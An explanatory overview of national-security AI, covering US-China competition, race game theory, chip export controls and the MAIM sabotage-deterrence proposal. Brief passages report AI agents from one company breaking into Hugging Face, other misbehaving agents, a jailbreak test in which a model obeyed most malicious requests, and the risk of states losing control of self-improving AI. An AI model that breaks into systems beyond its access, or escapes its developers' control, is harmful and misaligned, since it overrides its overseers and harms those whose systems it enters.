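# National-Security AI, Concentration of Power and the Zero-Sum View of the AI Race

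## What national-security AI is and why rivalry over it is feared

National-security AI is artificial intelligence that governments build or buy for defence, intelligence, cyber operations or internal security. It includes software made for a single military task and general models, such as the language models behind commercial chatbots, when soldiers, spies or police use them. The United States and China lead the field. Some strategists think that whichever gets far enough ahead could gain an advantage no rival can undo. Others worry more about what the two governments might do because they believe this.

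### What states use it for

Decision-support software combines sensor data, databases and intelligence reports to help commanders decide what to do, including which targets to strike. A prominent example is the Maven Smart System, made for the Pentagon by the American company Palantir. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes an official who said the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had begun. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. That figure doesn't show how many of the strikes depended on Maven or how many hit the wrong target, and it comes from an official who was promoting the system.

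Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Most attack drones are not yet this autonomous, but the war in Ukraine has brought them closer. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, credits Ukraine with transforming the use of cheap, disposable drones. A person still picks the target, but some of these drones now track it on their own over the last stretch of flight, when jamming has cut the operator's radio link.

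In cyber operations, AI can find flaws in software and write the code that exploits them. States keep most of their operations secret, so public tests of models give a better idea of what is possible. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one such test, in which British and American government institutes examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of the benchmarks, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can build a complete working attack from a known vulnerability. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

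For intelligence, the US Army is buying TITAN, a mobile ground station that sorts data from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors and passes on likely targets. Palantir and Anduril will deliver eight over 18 months, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (2026). Similar methods can also sort data about a country's own residents. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures, whose fears included pervasive surveillance and the suppression of dissent.

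General models increasingly do parts of this work. Bego notes that armed forces adapt commercial language models for intelligence analysis, command and targeting, and Pruet and colleagues think such models may change security more than specialised ones will. OpenAI sells general models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The Pentagon already depends on these models enough that changing supplier takes substantial work. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) describes a fast-tracked migration and the first deployments of frontier models (those among the most capable general models of their time) tuned for military use.

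In the strategic literature, superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and nobody has built it. The Trump administration uses the word much more loosely. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported in November that the Pentagon had renamed its AI office the "Super Intelligence" office on the president's orders.

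### Two kinds of concentrated power

People who worry that AI will concentrate power may mean one state's power over others. Or they may mean the power of a few people over their own state: a president, a security service or a group of executives who no longer need the cooperation of the officials, soldiers and voters they now depend on.

Either of these can happen without the other. A democracy could become militarily stronger than every rival and keep its courts and legislature working, while a weak dictatorship could use AI surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow without threatening any other country. They can also be reasons for opposite policies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead, and one of his fears was that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum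 and Dung call this fear reasonable in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), but reply that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States.

The usual term for power over other states is decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to mean a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. A country can be well ahead in AI and still lack this advantage if it cannot impose its will on a rival with nuclear weapons. Writers who think AI could give a country such a lead often picture an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the building of their successors until a lead of months becomes much larger.

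### Arms races and the security dilemma

In an arms race, states compete by building up their weapons, or the technology behind them, in response to one another. Sometimes one side wants conquest and the other arms to stop it. An arms race can also start without an aggressor, through what the political scientist John Herz called the security dilemma in 1950. With no authority above them, states have to protect themselves. The steps each one takes make the others less safe, so they respond in kind, and all of them can end up less secure even though none wanted a fight.

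Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is most severe when attack is easier than defence and a state cannot tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Experts disagree about whether AI will favour attackers, but it seems likely to make the two kinds of preparation hard to tell apart. A model that finds software flaws helps a defender to patch them and an attacker to break in, and a data centre can serve a bank or a weapons laboratory. Rendall and colleagues add that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles. Two governments may therefore judge the balance of power differently, and each may enter a crisis thinking it would win.

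Their paper sets out three dangers in a race to superintelligence. The United States might lose the race. The race might cause a war, because automation leaves less time for decisions in a crisis or because a state that is falling behind strikes first. Both countries might also lose control of what they are building. The authors are fairly cautious about predicting a first strike, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either power attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think the risk would be much higher if one side could see that the other's AI was already in an intelligence explosion.

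### Three games that "race" can mean

How bad the rivalry has to be depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. The tables below use game theory to show this. Each state either restrains itself, by holding back from the fastest and riskiest development, or races. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's. Higher is better, and the numbers are only illustrations.

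In a zero-sum game, one side's gain always equals the other's loss.

| Zero-sum game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a zero-sum game, the two sides' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so no agreement can make both better off. President Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, fits this view. But the view fails if there is an outcome both sides would hate, such as a nuclear war or an AI that neither can control, because both would gain by avoiding it.

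The prisoner's dilemma allows for such shared gains and still ends badly.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 4 each. Trust doesn't help, because a state that was certain its rival would hold back would still race. Only something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, can lead both to hold back.

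If the reward for racing alone falls from 5 to 3, perhaps because a state that rushes ahead seriously risks losing control of its own AI, the game becomes a trust dilemma. This is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

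Each state now wants to do whatever the other does. Mutual restraint is the best result for both, and once there neither has a reason to leave, but the same is true of mutual racing. What A does turns on what it expects of B. Let *p* be the chance, in A's estimate, that B will restrain itself. Restraint then earns A an average of 4*p*, since it gets 4 if B restrains and nothing if B races. Racing earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is at least as good when

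4*p* ≥ 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* ≥ 2/3.

At even odds, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so even a government that prefers mutual restraint will race. At 80 per cent confidence, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. Only A's belief about B differs between the two cases; both countries' aims are the same.

Verification, which lets each party check that the other is keeping an agreement, could help by raising *p*. It could also soften the worst outcome. If inspectors caught cheating early enough for the cheated side to recover some ground, raising its payoff from 0 to 1, the confidence A needs would drop from two thirds to one half.

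The prize for racing alone matters just as much. If it rises from 3 to 3.5, A needs 80 per cent confidence. At 4, A needs certainty, and above 4 the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Much of the argument about AI rivalry is therefore about the size of this prize, which people will set high if they expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage and low if they expect the winner to lose control of its AI.

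Real governments are internally divided and make many decisions at different times, and companies set much of the pace. Still, the American debate of autumn 2026 follows the trust dilemma fairly closely. After a run of incidents with misbehaving AI agents, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for "pacing" the frontier, or deliberately running research below full speed. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* replied that Washington would then have to make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return.

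### Where the United States and China stand

American companies have the better models, but estimates of their lead vary with who measures it and how. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put the lead at six to nine months in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla estimate of four months for Chinese models that anyone can download. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state newspaper, puts the best Chinese models within about 3 per cent of their American rivals' performance. A small gap on general measures can coexist with the 44-point gap in the July cyber test, and the particular skill probably matters more to a military buyer than the average. It is not settled how the Chinese companies have kept so close. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are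 tightening the gap with the US*, reports that American agencies accused six of them of training on American models, and that analysts also credit greater efficiency.

The gap in compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI, is much wider. Wang puts the American advantage at about seven to one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, puts it at six or seven to one, comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. Parrack also regards compute as the real American advantage, because China could erase a few months' lead in research through theft or copying. China will struggle to close the compute gap with domestic production. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that if Huawei can use only Chinese-made memory, the compute it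 produces could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

The two countries may also want different things. Chan (2026) told a committee of Congress in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways, partly because of their constraints.

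### Four answers

Strategists have drawn four broad conclusions from this. Some want democracies to hold the lead, and *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that they have a narrow window in which to pull ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), favors deterrence, in which rivals threaten to sabotage any project aimed at AI dominance so that no one gains by racing alone. A third group wants Washington and Beijing to agree to limits on the most dangerous development, with enough checking that each can trust the other to keep them. A fourth rejects the idea of a race, arguing that China does not appear to be racing and that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

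## The case for a lasting lead by the United States and its allies

People who want democracies to stay ahead in AI usually start from how much the winner stands to gain. If somebody is going to win, they would rather it were the United States and its allies than the Chinese Communist Party. Most of them add that a long lead would allow more time to make the technology safe.

### Aschenbrenner and the entente

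In "The free world must prevail", a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner compared a lead in superintelligence to the technological advantage of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition routed a large Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost very few soldiers, which Aschenbrenner attributed to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He argued that superintelligence would compress decades of weapons research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. Such a lead might even undo nuclear deterrence, he wrote, for example by making it possible to find submarines that now hide successfully.

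Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead makes safety possible. If its AI started behaving strangely, the United States could stop to work on the problem and still be in front if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead. A long lead would also let it offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for not building superintelligence themselves. He had little hope for a treaty between equals, because a country that broke it could quickly get too far ahead to catch.

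Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something similar in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which he called an "entente strategy". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) reproduces the main passage. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. The coalition's rivals would grow more isolated until they were better off giving up the contest. He wanted the coalition to gain a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", though elsewhere in the essay he hoped that democracies could make it durable.

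Amodei returned to this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he claimed that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity and that the critical period for AI probably falls within those years (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). If he is right, selling China chips now would give away the advantage when it matters most.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

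Anthropic developed this case into a full policy proposal in May 2026. The company competes with Chinese developers and would gain from several of the measures it recommends, so each step of its reasoning needs checking.

According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), autocrats have always been limited by their need for large numbers of people to watch and arrest everyone else, and powerful AI may remove that limit. The paper cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and intercepted communications. It also says that China's armed forces are buying commercial models, including DeepSeek's for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles, and could field a new capability within weeks. It adds that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds software flaws and combines them into attacks, the Chinese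 Communist Party would have had first use of it.

Anthropic next argues that compute determines who leads. For more than a decade, most gains in AI have come from using more of it. Better algorithms help too, but researchers find them by running experiments, which also takes compute. As AI systems do more of this research themselves, the side with more chips should also improve its algorithms faster.

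Anthropic says Chinese models are so close because Chinese developers have world-class talent and make up for their shortage of chips in two illicit or evasive ways. They smuggle American chips or rent them in foreign data centres. They also use thousands of fraudulent accounts with American companies for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If governments close both routes, Anthropic thinks it may be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

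Anthropic credits "an analysis" of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans for the estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It credits "one study" for the estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. The 11-to-1 ratio depends on that change of policy, so it does not conflict with the lower ratios that other analysts give for today. The comparison between Huawei and Nvidia is narrower, because it leaves out other chipmakers on both sides and any foreign chips that China obtains.

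Anthropic doesn't explain how it gets from compute to months, but a rough calculation gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Suppose both countries use their chips equally well, and China has *r* times less compute. If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, China reaches any given scale of training later by

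delay in years = log *r* / log *g*.

With *r* = 11, the delay is 18 to 21 months, well inside Anthropic's range. With *r* = 7, roughly today's gap, it is 15 to 17 months, but current estimates put Chinese models only four to nine months behind. Chinese developers are therefore doing better than their compute alone would suggest. Smuggled and rented chips can't fully explain this, because Rhodium Group's ratio already accounts for them. Distillation, good engineering or both may explain it. To the extent that engineering does, tighter controls will add fewer months to the lead than Anthropic hopes.

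Events since May have made this harder to dismiss. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, did poorly in that month's cyber test, but *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) describes it as ranking above most models from American companies. A supporter of Anthropic's view can attribute the high ranking to loopholes and the weak cyber result to a lack of compute. That may be correct, but because the explanation fits both results, neither is strong evidence for it. A better test would be whether Chinese models fall further behind if Washington closes the loopholes.

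Finally, Anthropic argues that a close race harms safety, because companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. With a large lead, it says, the United States could take more care and would have more influence over China in safety talks. To show what is at stake, Anthropic cites a finding that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations. It also cites an American government test that used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

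Those numbers show that Chinese safeguards were weaker, but not that close competition with China makes American companies careless. American companies compete with each other too, so a two-year national lead would not ease the pressure on a company whose nearest competitor is also American. In the summer of 2026, for example, the United States was ahead, and agents from an American company, OpenAI, still broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

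Anthropic's two scenarios follow from these steps. In the one it wants, all the leading developers are American, and China gets the abilities of 2028's best models only in 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models stay a few months behind, but the balance of power still shifts towards Beijing because the party puts them to use faster at home and sells cheap, adequate systems abroad. So even on Anthropic's account, having the better model isn't enough if a country doesn't also use it well. Anthropic recommends promoting American AI exports as well as restricting chips and distillation.

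### What Washington says it wants

The Trump administration shares the goal of leading and states it more bluntly. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, compared AI to the space race and opened with a statement from the president calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan proposed removing regulation to speed up development, building data centres and power plants, selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, and enforcing the chip controls more strictly.

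The National Security Strategy, which followed at the end of 2025, said that American technology and standards, in AI and other fields, should "drive the world forward". But it rejected global domination as a goal for the United States and spoke of stopping others from achieving it. The two documents are consistent if "dominance" means having the most successful technology industry and "domination" means ruling other countries, though a Chinese reader has no particular reason to make that distinction.

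The clearest official statements of 2026 concern chips. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced new restrictions in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), promising both to promote American technology around the world and to keep sensitive technology from being used against the country. The "super intelligence" in the title refers to existing AI chips and servers. Two weeks later, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Washington would tighten controls again if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

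### How the chip controls work

An export control usually requires a company to get a licence before it sends a controlled item to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The company must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, which can refuse. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, where American export law would not normally apply, but the foreign direct product rule extends that law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

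The bureau relies heavily on total processing performance, or TPP, to decide which chips are powerful enough to control. A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The modern controls date from October 2022, when the Biden administration required licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed weaker chips that fell outside the rules, and in 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its thresholds to catch them. Nvidia then made the H20, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400, for the Chinese market. In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, the bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule to control the supply of chips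 worldwide. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers and added a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened controls on chip exports. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20 to China, and in May it said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It allowed H20 sales again that summer. In December, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25 per cent of the proceeds went to the United States. The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20, which the administration had blocked eight months earlier. In January 2026 the bureau put the decision into effect by agreeing to consider applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

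The tightening of November 2026 mainly targeted rented chips. Export law had covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet, and Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on controlled chips in Southeast Asia. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to close this gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the new rule closes part of it. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H200s, far fewer than frontier training typically uses. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't stay under the limit by spreading its work across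 several sites. Data centres that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-based companies. This is awkward for an administration that wants the world to buy American AI, because it thinks chips leak to China from some of the markets it hopes to win.

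Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes a split within the administration over foreign sales of Nvidia chips, and *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the Situation Room. In its press release, the Commerce Department said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

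Part of the disagreement is over how to keep a lead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that licensed chip sales preserve American influence in China and that restrictions could hand Huawei a protected home market. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* contrasts this with Amodei's view that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Nvidia earns money from the sales and Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with the buyers, so both have a commercial interest in the policy.

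Enforcement has been so poor that nobody has yet seen what strict controls would do. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that after 11 hours of questioning Huang admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but maintained that the company hadn't known. At the next hearing, Senator Tim Scott said, "We are here today because our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

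### Triolo's objections

The technology analyst Paul Triolo thinks the whole approach is a mistake. In The Cairo Review in mid-2025, before the H200 decision, he argued that controls raise the risk of war. If officials believe that the first country to reach human-level AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, neither side will let the other get there without responding. Each side will also be unsure exactly how close the other is. A government that fears it is losing might attack data centres, and Beijing might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were nearing human-level AI with chips made there.

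Supporters of a lead can reply that a strong United States deters attack, and Anthropic expects an overwhelming AI advantage to do so. That is plausible once the advantage exists, but Triolo worries about the years before, when China can see it coming and still has time to act. Rendall and colleagues' doubts about a first strike are somewhat reassuring, but they carry less weight as governments come to believe what Aschenbrenner and Amodei say about how much the winner would gain.

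Triolo's second objection is that controls push China to build its own chip industry. He points to Huawei's efforts to rebuild the supply chain in China, and says that even Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, now more or less concedes that the controls sped China up. He also notes that some supporters expect the controls to take a decade to give America a clear advantage. He thinks that by then human-level AI will probably have arrived and China's chipmakers will have made great progress.

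Anthropic answers that Beijing was already trying as hard as it could. China launched its main semiconductor programmes years before the export controls. It still can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, or make enough of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

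The production figures support Anthropic's position for the next few years. Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's and, on the available estimates, that fraction is falling. The figures are weaker evidence about the 2030s, and controls could well reduce China's compute now while giving it a stronger chip industry later. Chinese analysts quoted by Tao in the state-run *Global Times* expect controls both to limit access to advanced compute and to speed the move to domestic chips. Whether this benefits Washington overall depends on when the critical period comes. If Amodei is right that it comes within a few years, reducing China's compute now matters more than losing the Chinese market later. If AI advances more slowly, or keeps mattering for decades, Triolo's objection gets stronger.

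Triolo's third complaint is that treating China as the enemy prevents any worldwide agreement on AI safety, since no such agreement can work without China. He quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The controls have not ruled out talks, as Trump and Xi Jinping continued to hold summits in 2026 with the main ones in place. Triolo's claim that they make trust harder to build is more plausible. His claim that China's leading AI companies have little or no connection with its military looks weaker now, if Anthropic is right about the armed forces' use of DeepSeek.

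### A lead for safety or a lead for dominance

Amodei shifted his emphasis in September 2026, when he joined the calls for pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that AI was advancing dangerously fast, largely because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that democratic governments then try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Common limits would also address competition between American companies, which a national lead does not reduce. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

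That is about the same length as the lead Anthropic hopes to lock in, and the United States can't both use those months for a pause and keep them as a lead. Suppose it is 24 months ahead and pauses for 18 to make its systems safe. If China continues at the same speed, the American lead falls to six months. A government should be willing to accept that loss if it wants the lead for safety, but not if it wants it for military superiority. Amodei's solution is to slow China as well. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that the right measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

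Outsiders will find it hard to tell the two motives apart while the lead is still growing, because both call for withholding chips, stopping distillation and building data centres. They could tell them apart later, when the leader either slowed down and shared the benefits or pressed its advantage. Anthropic has given one early signal by committing to the outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. But Anthropic won't decide how the United States uses its lead, and the Pentagon spent much of 2026 preparing to move its classified work off the company's models.

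In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the goal badly defined. He asks which capabilities the lead should cover, how large it must be, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when that also depends on factories, energy and alliances. These gaps matter for the question of motive because, if nobody can say how much of a lead is enough for safety, a rival can't expect the leader to stop at any point.

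Chinese officials describe the policy as an attempt to hold their country back. After the November rule, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of "typical economic coercion" and of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese industry, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). *Global Times* had already dismissed Amodei's September essay as hostile and driven by commercial interests. It quoted the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang, who thought it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to restrict its development.

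Xiang's point is fair, even though official statements and state newspapers are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think in private, and Beijing would object to the controls whatever their purpose. Amodei could answer that countries often negotiate from strength, and that China will have more reason to accept limits once it can't expect to win. But the chip controls would hurt China now, while the promised restraint and shared benefits would come later, from an American president who may not feel bound by the promise.

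## The case for deterring any state from seeking dominance

A strategy of staying ahead works only if the countries behind tolerate it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that they wouldn't, and expect rivals to sabotage any project that threatens to give one state dominance. They want governments to turn that expectation into a stable form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

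### Why a rival would not wait

The paper is partly a reply to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and had recommended a Manhattan Project for AI. Suppose the US government gathered its best researchers and chips in a desert compound to build superintelligence. If the Americans lost control of it, China could be destroyed along with everyone else, and if they kept control, they might be able to disarm China and dictate terms. If the Chinese government waited, China's survival would depend on the Americans keeping control of the system and choosing not to use it against China. The Chinese government could also see the compound by satellite and would have several ways to attack it.

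Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and the result could be an intelligence explosion. They also think a state that began a recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it.

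As evidence that leaders consider preventive attacks, they note that Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that American officials thought seriously about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The examples show that fear of a rising rival leads people to consider such attacks, but not that states carry them out.

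The threatened responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage that slows or spoils the training of a model, and then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Next come physical strikes, which the authors think are probably unnecessary, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They doubt that a state could protect itself by building data centres underground, because this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could interfere during construction.

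The payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma show how this could help. Racing alone earned 5, mutual restraint 4 and mutual racing 2. Let *m* be the chance that sabotage defeats a state that races alone, and suppose that a defeated state ends up with 2. Racing alone is then worth

5(1 − *m*) + 2*m* = 5 − 3*m*,

which is less than 4 once *m* is above one third. Sabotage that works a little more than a third of the time would therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. But if world domination is worth 20 instead of 5, sabotage has to work about 89 per cent of the time. So MAIM needs the most reliable sabotage in just the situation its authors fear, where the winner takes everything.

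### Keeping the threat stable

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that something like MAIM already exists, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to defend. Left alone, though, it could lead to panic or war. To make it more stable, they propose that governments tell each other which projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond. They also want governments to prepare cyberattacks so that they don't have to use missiles, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in the treaty of 1972.

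The threat of sabotage is also meant to give states a reason to accept inspections, which would spare data centres that only serve consumers from attack. AI systems might do some of the inspecting and protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether it was breaking the rules. The standoff is meant to be temporary and to buy time to agree on better checks and perhaps on shared off-switches.

MAIM is one of three parts of their strategy. Terrorists may not respond to threats as governments do, so the second part, nonproliferation, aims to keep dangerous AI out of their hands. It would require sellers to account for every advanced chip, companies to guard their model weights, and developers to build in safeguards against misuse. The third part, competitiveness, covers ways a state can grow stronger without seeking dominance, such as making chips at home in case war cuts off supplies from Taiwan,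 buying drones, and letting in more foreign scientists.

These parts conflict over security at AI companies. Better security would keep model weights from terrorists, but it would also keep out the foreign spies on whom MAIM depends. Inspections could ease the conflict if governments agreed to them before the companies tightened their security.

### Seeing the red line in time

To deter a rival, a state needs a red line it can see the rival crossing, enough time to respond, a threat the rival believes, and a way to give the rival reason to think that holding back will be rewarded. Critics have found fault with MAIM on all four points.

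Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research as the red line. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of superintelligence, replies in *Refining MAIM* that this is about as late as a state could possibly react. It is also hard to say when a company has crossed the line, because each new model does a little more of the research than the one before. Events so far support that objection. AI already helps to build its successors, as Amodei warned in September 2026, and no rival has treated any particular step as grounds for an attack. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them, which outsiders can watch more easily. That would also delay much useful AI.

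*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Continuing talks could make the line for AI clearer, and if talks failed, a small act of sabotage would serve as a warning. This argument answers the demand for precision well, but it is weaker when progress is gradual, because the automation of research may be less obvious than a blackout.

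Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that governments could observe a rival's AI progress well enough to know when to sabotage it. Spies can count chips and data centres, but advances in algorithms are harder to observe. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and sabotage a harmless project, or it might miss a new technique until it was too late to respond. Fear of the second mistake makes the first more likely. Each side may also decide to strike first because it expects the other to strike on weak evidence.

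Spying creates its own problem, because a spy who can check a project's progress can often steal from it too. Hendrycks and colleagues include the theft of model weights on their escalation ladder, as a form of covert sabotage. Theft narrows the gap between rivals, but it also helps the thief to race, and the victim has no good way to tell which purpose the thief had.

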